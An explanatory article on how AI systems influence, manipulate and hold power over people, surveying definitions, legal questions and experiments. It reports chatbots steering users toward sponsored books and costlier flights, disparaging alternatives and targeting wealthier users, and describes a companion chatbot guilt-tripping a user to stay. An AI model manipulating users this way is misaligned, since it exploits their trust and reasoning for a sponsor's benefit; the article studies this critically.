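# Control, influence and manipulation by AI systems: definitions, power and legal duties

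## Influence, manipulation, control and power: the basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems influence people when they change what people believe, want or do. A video site's ranking software does this by choosing which video comes next, and a chatbot, a program that answers in ordinary language, does it by giving advice. Much of this influence is harmless or useful. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers study influence that may not be, because it bypasses people's reasoning, and they also study the power that AI systems give to whoever sets them up. By October 2026, more than 1.2 billion people a week used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it, according to the company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

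### One recommendation, five kinds of influence

Suppose a woman's vacuum cleaner has broken and she asks an online shop's chatbot what to buy. The shop stocks one machine at $120 and another at $210. The chatbot recommends the $210 machine in every version of this example, and only the means it uses change.

It might write that the more expensive machine has a brush for pet hair, which she asked about, and weighs two kilos less, with a link to the test results. This is *rational persuasion*, which means influence through reasons and evidence that a person can examine and reject. The shop may well earn more on that machine, but this alone does not make the reasons bad, since she can check them regardless of why they were offered.

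If the chatbot writes that the maker has recalled the $120 machine, when there has been no recall, that is *deception*. It works by giving her a false belief, though her reasoning from that belief is still sound.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term *nudge* for a subtle, non-coercive influence deliberately built into a decision to help people choose better. The chatbot nudges the customer if it describes both machines accurately but lists the more expensive one first because it lasts longer and the shop has found that buyers of the cheaper one regret it. She can still scroll past it. If the shop instead hid the cheaper machine three menus deep to protect its margin, the design would be a *dark pattern*, an interface that pushes users into choices they would not otherwise make.

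Philosophers dispute whether nudges manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the case of a surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that fewer would agree if they heard of a 10% death rate. Defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to present the figure somehow, just as a shop has to list something first. The entry responds with the example of a man on a crowded underground train, who cannot avoid bumping into people but is not therefore entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door.

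*Manipulation*, in the everyday sense, gets around or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it, though the exact definition is disputed. Suppose the woman has mentioned a crawling baby and her worry that she is not coping. The chatbot writes that most mothers would not feel right putting a baby on a floor cleaned with the basic model. That may be true, but it uses her guilt to sell the other model, and her guilt has nothing to do with how well either machine cleans. The Stanford entry lists guilt among ten everyday tactics, along with nagging, warning someone that friends will disapprove, and making someone doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the adviser's.

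*Coercion* removes options or attaches threats to them. The chatbot tells her that the shop will cancel the $80 of credit in her account unless she buys the $210 machine tonight. She understands her situation, but the shop has made one of her choices worse.

Real sales talk tends to fall between these cases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. On an ordinary search page that moved sponsored titles up the list, 22.4% of readers chose one, about the rate expected by chance. When a chatbot had instructions to persuade, 61.2% did. The chatbots seldom invented facts. They praised sponsored books in superlatives and tied them to the reader's tastes, while giving other books caveats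 or brief, neutral descriptions. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot disparaged the alternatives, but the researchers did not assign the tactics, so they could not show that the tactics caused the choices.

Almost any sentence in those chats could pass as a bookseller's opinion. The bias was in the overall pattern, and only 22.3% of the readers facing open persuasion reported noticing any. It is less clear whether they were worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest, and readers who had faced persuasion turned down a dollar to keep their book about as often as the others did. If the chatbots wronged these readers, it was mostly through *process harm*, the undermining of someone's reasoning, rather than *outcome harm*, the damage that follows from the resulting choice.

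### Four routes of influence

AI systems reach people by ranking content, by writing it, by holding a conversation and by acting on someone's behalf.

Ranking orders material that other people have made. However skilfully a propagandist writes a post, its reach depends on the platform's recommender system, the software that selects and orders what each user sees, as Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024) points out. The effect of position alone can be small. When Salvi and colleagues had a chatbot show sponsored books first but describe them neutrally, 26.8% of readers chose one, not reliably more than with search. But the study covered a single shopping session of a few minutes, whereas a social media feed ranks material for the same person day after day.

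AI systems also write text, some of which people send under their own names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a review of research prepared with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of an AI system's suggestions. The writers' own opinions moved about 13 percentage points towards the suggested ones, and fewer than 30% of the writers noticed that the suggestions were slanted.

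In a conversation, an AI system can use a person's replies to infer what they care about, identify which argument failed and try a different one. Bengio and colleagues report recent evidence that people find AI-generated content more persuasive when they have interacted with the system for longer and in more personal ways.

An AI *agent*, a system that carries out tasks such as bookings and purchases, can influence the result without changing anyone's mind. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) isolates one way to do this, which is choosing which questions to ask. In 40 simulated shopping cases, an agent chose the sponsored product 40% of the time when it asked neutral questions and 70% of the time when its questions were targeted to favour the sponsor. The targeted questions made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none. Because the shoppers were simulated,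 the percentages may not apply to people, but the mechanism probably does, since an agent can only weigh the preferences it has asked about or been told.

### Where a system's aims come from

A chatbot may push the more expensive vacuum cleaner without having anything like a wish to sell it. Its tendencies come partly from training. Developers of a recommender system may adjust it to produce more clicks. Developers of a chatbot commonly have people rate its answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kinds they rate highly. Neither clicks nor ratings measure whether the user was well served, and flattery can increase both. Bengio and colleagues warn that training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating users, which would make manipulative answers more common without anyone asking for them.

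Besides training, a chatbot's behaviour depends on standing instructions. The company that runs it can write a *system prompt*, a text that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models, the systems behind chatbots, a system prompt suggesting that they favour certain airlines that paid the company a commission. Each model then had to recommend either an unsponsored flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the leading models of early 2026, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Since the instruction was the same, the differences must come from the models themselves, and so largely from how their developers trained them. The models also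 recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

A user can resist sponsored recommendations with her own instructions. *Just Ask for a Table*, a follow-up from May 2026, repeated the flight test on twelve models and added requests that an ordinary user might type. It reports that about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) asking for a comparison table were enough to defeat the sponsored recommendations. That fits the idea of rational persuasion, since a table lets her compare prices, but she has to suspect that she needs one before she will ask for it.

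A business model lies behind the instructions. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, in addition to subscriptions and usage fees, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In its announcement of the test, *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers and would be labelled and visually separate from them. The company chooses which advertisements to show by matching them with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to advertisements.

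If OpenAI keeps to this, its arrangement differs from those that Salvi and Wu tested, where the promotion was part of the advice. Outsiders would struggle to check whether it does, because auditing such a system is hard without access to its objectives and logs, as Salvi and colleagues note. The separation is also weaker in "Sponsored Agents", a format that OpenAI began testing in September 2026. According to the company's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, a user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the advertised business sponsors.

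### Who is involved

In the vacuum cleaner example, the *user* is the woman who asked for advice. The *provider* is the company that developed the AI system, or had it developed, and put it on the market. The shop is the *deployer*, the body that uses the system in its own service. The manufacturer that pays the shop for each $210 machine sold is in the position of an *advertiser*. The companies' *owners* can replace the managers and decide what the business is for. One company can have two of these roles, as OpenAI does as both provider and deployer of ChatGPT.

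| Party | What it can change |
|---|---|
| User | Her question, her own instructions, whether she follows the advice |
| Provider | How the model is trained and what it refuses to do |
| Deployer | The standing instructions, the products on offer, the screen layout |
| Advertiser | The payment, and the content of its own advertisements |
| Owner | The business model, and who runs the company |

Blame is hard to place when each party supplies only a part. The shop wrote one sentence about preferred brands, the provider trained a model that follows such sentences, and the manufacturer paid a commission. The Cardiff essays also describe a harder case, unwitting manipulation, in which a system produces manipulative content although the people using it have no bad intentions. Still, deployers sometimes have to answer for what their chatbots write. Wu and colleagues cite Air Canada, which eventually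 had to honour a refund policy its chatbot made up.

### Control, power over and autonomy

*Control* is the ability to steer a person or system towards one's own goal by observing it, acting on it and correcting course. A thermostat controls a room's temperature in this sense. A billboard influences drivers but doesn't control them, because it has no feedback on how they respond. A chatbot that reads the woman's reply and changes its pitch both observes and corrects course. How much control it has depends on how reliably she ends up buying the machine.

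*Power over* someone is the ability to significantly affect her interests, options, beliefs or desires when she cannot do the same in return. The shop can change the advice all its customers get by editing one sentence of its instructions, and no customer can do anything comparable to the shop. The shop has this power even when it doesn't edit the sentence. Manipulation is one way of using such power. In *Manipulation in politics*, Noggle (2021) classifies manipulation as a form of power because it gets a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. Noggle considers it important, and difficult, to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, coercion and physical force.

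*Autonomy* is a person's capacity to make decisions based on her own reasons and values. Bengio and colleagues divide it into authenticity (her values and motives are really her own) and agency (she has the opportunity and freedom to act on them). They treat competence, such as understanding and planning, as supporting both. In one of the vacuum cleaner stories, the threat to the woman's credit restricts her agency without changing her values. In another, the remark about the baby affects her authenticity by interfering with why she wants a machine, though she remains free to buy either one. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of autonomy for dealings between people and AI systems, which makes any loss of it hard to measure.

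### Why the definitions matter for law

A law against manipulation has to define what it forbids, and the obvious definitions work badly. One broad definition counts all influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. This would include guilt-laden sales pitches, but also jingles, charm, attractive packaging and much ordinary advertising. The Stanford entry points out that anyone who adopts this definition and holds that manipulation is always wrong must conclude that only rational persuasion is ever legitimate, which few people would accept. Philosophers also disagree about whether advertising is manipulative. Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp have argued that advertising can be manipulative when it does more than inform, while Robert Arrington held that it very seldom manipulates people.

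A narrow definition of manipulation might include only influence that bypasses a person's deliberation altogether, as subliminal messages are popularly thought to do. According to the entry, none of its ten everyday tactics would then count as manipulation, because a person who gives in to nagging or guilt has still deliberated. A ban based on this definition would apply only to techniques that hardly exist, so the tactics people actually use would still be allowed.

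Definitions between these extremes also have gaps. Ienca (2023), in *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation*, proposes four requirements: intention, an outcome that favours one side, lack of transparency, and a violation of autonomy. A shop could label the $210 machine "Sponsored" and claim that it was transparent and so did not manipulate anyone. Yet when Salvi and colleagues warned readers in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, down from 61.2%, and the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. The intention requirement would exclude the unwitting manipulation that the Cardiff essays describe. Competing theories of manipulation handle such cases differently, and Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, writes that philosophy still lacks a wide theory of manipulation.

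The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reflects the same uncertainty. It describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts this with honest, rational argument that leads them to endorse their new beliefs authentically. It calls the distinction contentious in practice, because researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The definition also leaves hard cases, such as the mother in the example, who may see exactly what the remark about her baby is meant to do and still feel guilty. Partly because the line is uncertain, the report also covers persuasion that many would welcome. For example, it cites an experiment with 2,190 people in which short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. According to the report, measures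 against manipulation will probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications of AI.

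## Philosophical definitions of manipulation

Between the very broad and the very narrow definitions of manipulation lie several that philosophers have worked out in detail. Five of them matter for AI systems, and they give different answers in cases like these four:

- A social media platform infers from a fifteen-year-old's posts that she feels worthless, and at that moment shows her an advertisement for skin cream.
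- A user says goodnight to a companion chatbot, a program built for continuing, relationship-like conversation. It replies that it will be miserable all evening if he goes, and adds that it is telling him this so that he will stay. He stays.
- A shop's chatbot gives a customer accurate reasons to buy a certain vacuum cleaner. It does not mention that the manufacturer pays for recommendations.
- A video feed learns that alarming clips late at night keep people watching. Its users sleep less than they want to. The engineers asked only for more viewing time, and nobody meant to cost anyone any sleep.

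### Must manipulation be hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a vulnerability in how he decides. Influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it, even if he tried to work out what was affecting him. The vulnerability may be one that most people share, such as a readiness to follow the crowd, or a personal one, such as debt or a bad week at school. Lying is one way to influence someone covertly, so deception is a special case of manipulation.

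Susser and colleagues reach this definition by comparing manipulation with persuasion and coercion. Persuasion and coercion are morally very different, but both are usually open. A person who hears an argument or a threat knows what is influencing her and can take it into account. Someone under a hidden influence can't, and may end up pursuing aims she did not choose or acting for reasons that are not really her own. For this reason, they hold that even well-meant manipulation does harm. If someone secretly steers a man into eating well and exercising, he becomes healthier but no longer understands his own behaviour. They accept that the benefit can sometimes outweigh this harm, for instance when the manipulation saves his life.

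The teenager in the first case comes from the work of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when young users felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure" from their posts, pictures and other activity. Facebook said that it had never used the information to target advertisements at teenagers, but did not deny that it could. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) leaves out Facebook's denial and states that Facebook lets advertisers target vulnerable teenagers when they feel "worthless". The newspaper's report is evidence that the company could do this, but not that it did.

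Their other main example concerns work at Uber, which cannot order its drivers to stay on for another two hours, as a factory manager might. When a driver tried to log off, the app reminded her of her progress towards an earnings goal, which exploits the common wish to finish what one has started. Uber's competitor Lyft set drivers game-like challenges and gave them badges for completing them. Susser and colleagues do not call all such practices manipulation, since many people probably understand what they are facing. Under their definition, the same reminder can manipulate a driver in her first week but not a colleague who has seen through it, even though Uber treated both alike.

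Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, takes this dependence on the victim as a sign that the definition is wrong. He begins with counterexamples. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father wants his daughter to cancel a trip to New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. He does this openly, and she cancels out of guilt. In another, a woman who works in online marketing notices more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why the companies have targeted her, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

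Susser and colleagues anticipate the example of the guilt trip. They suspect that in such cases the manipulator usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. Once the target knows about an influence, they argue, she can weigh it with her other considerations, so strictly speaking the manipulation has failed. This claim is partly empirical, and some evidence counts against it. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, warning readers and labelling the sponsored books did not reliably reduce how many readers chose them. Susser and colleagues themselves doubt that a warning alone is enough, because a person would also have to understand who is influencing her, how, and why.

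Klenk's deeper argument against requiring manipulation to be hidden does not depend on intuitions about guilt. A car salesman might play on a buyer's pride by asking him to imagine what his colleagues will think. If manipulation has to be hidden, whether the salesman manipulated the buyer depends on whether the buyer saw through him, perhaps by luck, even though the salesman did the same thing either way. The requirement also seems to make a buyer who could have seen through the tactic share the blame, and it would let a government claim to be fighting manipulation by educating the public while leaving the salesmen alone.

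This is a good objection to making successful manipulation depend on the victim's ignorance. It is weaker against the account as a whole, because Susser and colleagues treat the *attempt* to hide the influence as central, and a law could punish the attempt. But the companion chatbot openly states what it is doing and why, so they would have to classify its appeal as some other wrong, and a regulator who followed them would need a second rule for it.

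### Influence chosen because it works

On Klenk's own account, whether an act is manipulative depends on how the manipulator chooses a method, not on the victim's awareness. *M* manipulates *S* if and only if *M* aims to get *S* to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to *S* whatever reasons *S* may have to do, think or feel it. A salesman who sincerely believes that the buyer has good reasons to want the car still acts manipulatively if he plays on the buyer's pride and would have done so whether or not this showed the buyer any of those reasons.

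The account preserves part of the worry about hidden influence, namely that manipulation often leaves people unaware of matters that concern their lives. It also covers the cases of the father and the baby advertisements. Klenk first called such influence "careless" but, in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), prefers "indifferent", because manipulators often plan very carefully and are indifferent only to whether they reveal reasons.

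The problem with Klenk's definition is its breadth. A job applicant wears a suit because suits make a good impression. One day's clothes are poor evidence of how he will work, and he would wear the suit whether or not it gave the employer a reason to hire him. By this definition, then, he is manipulating her. Klenk accepts that very many economic dealings are also manipulative in his sense, as is much of what parents do with small children. He replies that calling something manipulative in this sense leaves open whether it is wrong.

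That reply is consistent, but it leaves open the question a regulator needs answered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who adopts a morally neutral definition of manipulation still has to explain what makes some manipulation immoral and some not.

### Mistakes and disrespect

*Manipulation* (Noggle, 2025) starts from how the influence affects the target's thinking. In 1996, Noggle had defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago causes all three failings in Othello. Most people would also call a teenager manipulative for nagging his parents for a new phone, but nagging need not give them any false belief or unsuitable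 feeling.

Noggle's present theory, the Mistake Account, therefore holds that an influence is manipulative if it operates by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty mental state or an *akratic* choice, one made against one's better judgement through weakness of will. On this view, the parents know that they shouldn't buy the phone, but the nagging wears them down.

The Mistake Account is attractive because it treats trickery and pressure as two forms of one thing. Other writers list them as alternatives. Kenton and colleagues, in a 2021 proposal for AI systems that use language, listed bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and pressure. Klenk objects that such lists make practical work harder, since a measure against one item may do nothing about another. For example, a disclaimer may help against hidden influence but is useless against nagging. The Mistake Account also offers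 an explanation of why manipulation is presumptively wrong: making a mistake is bad, and the manipulator gets someone to make one.

Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure works through weakness of will. Parents who are not weak-willed might still give in to a teenager's nagging because they calmly judge that a quiet month is worth the price of the phone. The nagging then works without anyone making a mistake. A defender of the account can answer that the teenager has attached a penalty to refusal, which is closer to hard bargaining than to manipulation. This won't satisfy readers who are sure that all nagging is manipulative. Noggle and Cohen comment on each other's theories in a 2026 special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics.

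A definition based on ideals must also specify whose ideals count. If they are the influencer's own, as in Noggle's earlier work, then an advertiser who sincerely believes that teenage girls ought to worry about their skin does not manipulate them by making them worry. Werner (2024) argues against Noggle that the validity of the influencer's beliefs about the target's ideal state matters even in an account centred on the influencer. The alternative is an objective standard, but then somebody has to decide how much insecurity is appropriate to a fifteen-year-old's situation, and few people would want a government agency to do that.

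Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped introduce the term "nudge", doubts in *Manipulation* that one definition can cover everything people call manipulation. His main proposal, in the words of *Defining Manipulation* (2025), defines it as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This definition leaves open whether manipulation is wrong in a given case, so a doctor may be right to manipulate a patient for the sake of her health. Still, it hints at why manipulation is usually wrong. According to *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), manipulation insults people's dignity by depriving them of agency, and it replaces the choices of people who probably know most about their own lives with those of outsiders who know less.

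In earlier work, Sunstein called an action manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's capacity for reflection. Harmless influences that leave no room for reflection are a problem for this definition. A passenger who sees a lorry pull out and yells at the driver does not appeal to his capacity for deliberation, but she has done nothing wrong. People also constantly accept what a reliable friend tells them without thinking it over. Klenk argues that the definition takes too narrow a view of good influence, since people often have good reasons for unreflective reactions, and that it relies on an unstated theory of which influence is appropriate.

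A defender can reply that respecting a capacity doesn't require calling on it at every moment. The driver, if asked later, would be glad of the yell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein also proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and holds that, for this purpose, an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. That may well be right, but the definition then depends mostly on the word "respect", and two sensible officials could disagree about whether the companion chatbot respects its user by being so frank with him.

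### A test by better conditions for judgment

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, offers a definition specifically for AI systems. It compares what a person does after reading an AI system's statement with what she would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*, and it doesn't refer to the system's mind or to any trick or tactic. She is in these conditions if someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to her question or choice, and has given her enough time to think for a question or choice of that difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet.

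On Tarsney's account, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Suppose a customer thinks the cheaper vacuum cleaner has a 30% chance of lasting five years, but would think the chance was 60% after seeing all the published tests. A statement that tends to lower her estimate to 20% is deceptive. A statement that tends to raise it to 95% is also deceptive, because it moves her from 30 points away from 60% to 35 points away. A statement that tends to raise it to 80% is not deceptive, though it overshoots, because she ends up only 20 points away. For questions with more than two possible answers, Tarsney suggests using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

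Manipulation is the same idea applied to choices, where distance is harder to measure. Suppose the customer would have chosen option *O* if the chatbot had written nothing. The chatbot's statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose an option that she would, from the semi-ideal standpoint, regard as worse than *O* for her actual situation. Her actual situation matters because a fully informed version of herself would not need to read reviews, but would still advise the real customer to read them.

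The conditions are only *semi*-ideal because Tarsney does not assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions from what she sees. He wants a test that researchers could run on real people, at least roughly, without first settling what is rational or good. Otherwise, he argues, a developer could build a system that conceals evidence about a vaccine's side effects to protect the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

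This modesty has the odd consequence that if someone would still believe vaccines are dangerous after weeks with everything on the public internet, a chatbot that convinces her otherwise with sound evidence has deceived her. Tarsney can accept this because the definition keeps developers and regulators from deciding which beliefs people ought to hold. But it is a serious drawback in any field where the public record contains a lot of unreliable material.

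A more familiar objection is that influence can be manipulative even when it benefits the person influenced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided, on her own and for good reasons, to leave an abusive partner, but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Since she would endorse the result, Tarsney's definition does not count the tactic as manipulation. Yet it seems plausible that honest help, if possible, would have been better. Tarsney replies that definitions which focus on process count too much as manipulation. For example, people take a very trustworthy adviser's word without deliberating, and there is nothing wrong with that. This shows that skipping deliberation is not enough for manipulation, but not that only the result matters. A person who values running her own life may object to being steered, even toward a result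 she endorses.

### The four cases compared

The verdicts below come from applying each definition's conditions to the four cases. In several places another reader could reasonably apply them differently.

| Manipulation is... | Teenager's advertisement | Chatbot's open guilt trip | Accurate but secretly sponsored advice | Feed that costs people sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if she cannot easily discover why she saw it | No, because it is open | Probably | No, because nobody intended it |
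| Indifference to revealing reasons | Yes | Yes | Only if the chatbot would have used whatever sold | Yes, judging by the feed's function |
| Inducing a mistake | Yes, if it works through excessive insecurity | Yes, if his guilt is unfounded or he thinks he should go | Only if false trust in its impartiality sways her | Yes, unless someone must attempt it |
| Disrespect for reflective choice | Yes | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
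| Leading away from choices one would endorse | Yes, if she would then reject the cream | Yes, if he would rather have gone | Only if she would otherwise have chosen better | Yes, if the test extends to ranking |

The teenager's advertisement is the easy case. Susser and colleagues condemn a similar one, in which a psychiatrist advertises to people he suspects are depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. But even in the teenager's case, the timing doesn't matter on Tarsney's view if the cream is good and cheap and she would buy it on reflection.

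The sponsored advice is much harder to classify, because its arguments are open to inspection and only the reason for offering them is hidden. Susser and colleagues would probably still object to it. They compare advertisements disguised as ordinary content to a Trojan horse, because a person thinks less carefully about a sales pitch when she does not know that it is one. For Noggle, the hidden payment matters if it gives her a false belief about the adviser that affects her choice. For Tarsney, it matters only if it leads her to buy something worse. Tarsney's definition may therefore not cover the bookshop experiment, where the chatbots changed what readers chose without clearly leaving them worse off. Anyone who thinks those chatbots wronged their readers has a reason to want a definition that also considers how a choice was influenced.

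### When nobody intends the influence

People usually assume that a manipulator has a plan. The traditional philosophical definition of deception requires even more, since the deceiver must intend someone to believe something that the deceiver believes is false. Tarsney explains why this definition is difficult to apply to AI. Philosophers disagree about whether current systems have beliefs and intentions at all. Even if they agreed that some do, they would struggle to establish which beliefs and intentions a particular system has, because they couldn't rely on introspection and thousands of years of shared experience, as they can with other people.

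In some cases, the humans behind the software have the intention. A swindler who has a chatbot write his emails, for example, intends to deceive. But Klenk describes automated A/B testing, in which software shows visitors two versions of a web page and adopts the one that sells more. The winning version may contain a dark pattern that no employee designed or noticed. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* likewise objects to theories built on intention because the intent behind a digital influence is often elusive.

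The definition by Susser and colleagues is the hardest to apply to this case. They could point out that the video company intended to keep people watching, but their definition also requires the influencer to target a vulnerability, and here the software found the vulnerability on its own. Noggle's earlier definitions refer to an attempt, so they would exclude the feed for the same reason. His 2025 definition concerns how an influence operates and can include the feed, since watching one more clip at two in the morning is often a textbook case of weakness of will. Sunstein's definition does not mention intention either, but respect is normally something people show, and it is a stretch to say that a ranking formula has failed to show it. Even so, Sunstein puts an AI feed that maximises engagement first in a list of eight cases that he asks readers to judge.

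Klenk avoids the problem by replacing intention with function. The function of a "watch next video" button is to keep the user watching, whatever anyone intended. The button is manipulative because its function is not to reveal reasons. Klenk admits that this definition might make every generative AI system manipulative, since producing likely text is not the same as revealing reasons either. He suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. This seems feasible with chatbots. *Just Ask for a Table* came close to making this comparison by accident, when a short request for a comparison table was enough to defeat the sponsored flight recommendations. In an earlier paper, Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons at all, as most could not even represent cause and effect. That doubt applies more to recommender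 systems than to current chatbots, which will list the reasons for and against a purchase if someone asks.

Some accounts take a middle position on intention. *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) holds that a system can deceive only if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals, and grades such systems by skill, inclination and three other features. Carroll and colleagues ask only whether a system behaves *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Tarsney thinks this "as if" test keeps most of the difficulty of attributing intentions, because a system's behaviour may push people in a consistent direction without fitting any coherent set of aims. He drops intention altogether, arguing that a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous regardless of what goes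 on inside it.

A definition of manipulation that drops intention leaves out something that matters to blame. Most people would judge the engineers of the video feed less harshly than a company that went looking for unhappy teenagers. Such a definition is therefore better suited to rules that make a company test and repair a product than to rules that punish someone for a wrong.

### Should AI meet a stricter standard than people?

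Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than human communication does. Society tolerates much mild deception. Lawyers profess confidence in clients they doubt, and a car maker advertises its safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. Tarsney thinks this is tolerable because people expect it and make allowances, and because they are roughly equal in intelligence and skill, so nobody can gain too much by subtle means. AI systems may undermine both conditions. They can hold individual conversations with millions of people at once, they may learn to mislead without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty, and people may come to rely on them without checking, as Tarsney says he does with navigation apps, which could easily route him past particular billboards.

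The claim about superior skill is the weakest part. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids*, reads the research as suggesting that AI is roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts, and considers some of the worries overblown. The bookshop experiment does not show whether chatbots are more persuasive than people, because it compared them with a search page rather than a human bookseller. It does support the point about expectations. Most of the readers who faced open persuasion reported no bias, which suggests that people do not yet allow for bias in a chatbot as they do in a salesman.

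A chatbot no more persuasive than an average salesman could shift far more choices than any salesman if it talked to everyone at once on one company's instructions. McKenna's central worry is similar: persuasive AI may give a small number of powerful actors too much influence. But a national advertising campaign written entirely by people also reaches millions, and a pensioner who uses a chatbot to polish a letter to her council has produced AI-generated content without any of the features that worry Tarsney. His argument justifies stricter standards for influence that is large in scale, adapted to the individual and hard to recognise. AI systems often produce such influence, but AI authorship is a rough guide to it.

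Tarsney also argues from enforcement, citing Evans and colleagues, who suggest that AI systems could consistently meet higher standards than people, that checking them would be cheaper, and that a machine's freedom to lie deserves less protection than a person's. This argument is persuasive for a company's own chatbot, but less so when a person or a political campaign uses an AI system to speak, since the speaker's freedom is then at stake too. Tarsney makes some allowance for this by proposing a fairly mild remedy for potentially misleading AI content in marketing and politics. He would have other AI systems, trained to detect misleading statements, add context to such content, and does not propose to ban all of it.

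### What a regulator would have to prove

The definition of manipulation largely determines which facts an authority must establish to enforce any ban on it, including the one in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act.

If manipulation is hidden influence, the regulator must prove that the company meant to influence people, that it exploited a vulnerability, and that users neither knew about the influence nor could easily have discovered it. Internal documents might prove the intention. Surveys could show how many users noticed the influence, as Salvi and colleagues' did. The company's best defence would be a label or a paragraph in its terms of service, and the dispute would then be whether an ordinary user could have understood from it that they were being influenced and how.

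Klenk's definition requires no evidence about any user's state of mind. The regulator would look at design documents, test results and the measures managers used to judge success to find out why the company chose a particular notification or phrase. If the company tested ten goodnight messages and kept the one after which the most users stayed, that would be strong evidence of indifference. But much ordinary selling also meets the definition, so the regulator would need some further ground for acting, such as the user's age or the harm done.

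Under the Mistake Account, the case depends on how the influence worked. The regulator could argue that the user's guilt was unfounded, but it would have to prove that the companion chatbot could not feel miserable all evening, or at least that the company had no reason to think it could. It may be easier to show that the user acted against his own judgement, especially if he had just written that he needed to sleep. Sunstein's definition requires less proof, but a court would have to decide what counts as respecting a person's choice, and it would probably want a list of forbidden practices to go with the general rule.

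Tarsney's test requires three measurements: what people choose without the AI system, what they choose after using it, and what they endorse once they have had the relevant information and time to think. None of these requires access to the company's files. Tarsney estimates that testing even one model would take thousands of hours of human labour, and companies can cheaply produce new variants, so he considers such testing unrealistic on a large scale. He suggests automating part of it, and proposes that AI-generated content should carry a record of the model that produced it, the prompt, and the full original output.

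A record of the prompt would help identify manipulation under almost any of the definitions. It would have revealed the sponsor of the vacuum cleaner advice, and it would expose any company that used the airline instructions from Wu and colleagues' experiment. It would not help with the video feed, because nobody wrote an instruction to keep people awake. In that case, the regulator would have to examine what the engineers trained the system to maximise, or run an experiment on its users.

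## Philosophical accounts of power held through AI

To enforce a ban on manipulation, a regulator has to find a particular message, notification or ranking and show what was wrong with it. Some philosophers first ask who is in a position to influence others through AI systems, and what entitles them to that position. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title term for automated systems through which some people exercise power over others, by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options are. A search engine, a bank's loan software and a chatbot can all be automatic authorities.

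### Power to and power over

*Power to* do something is the ability to do it. A builder who cannot afford a lawyer gains *power to* when a chatbot explains a contract to him. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, expects AI to increase such abilities mostly for people who are already well off, though language models may also help those who cannot pay for expert advice. He sets *power to* aside because he thinks theories of fair distribution can largely deal with it.

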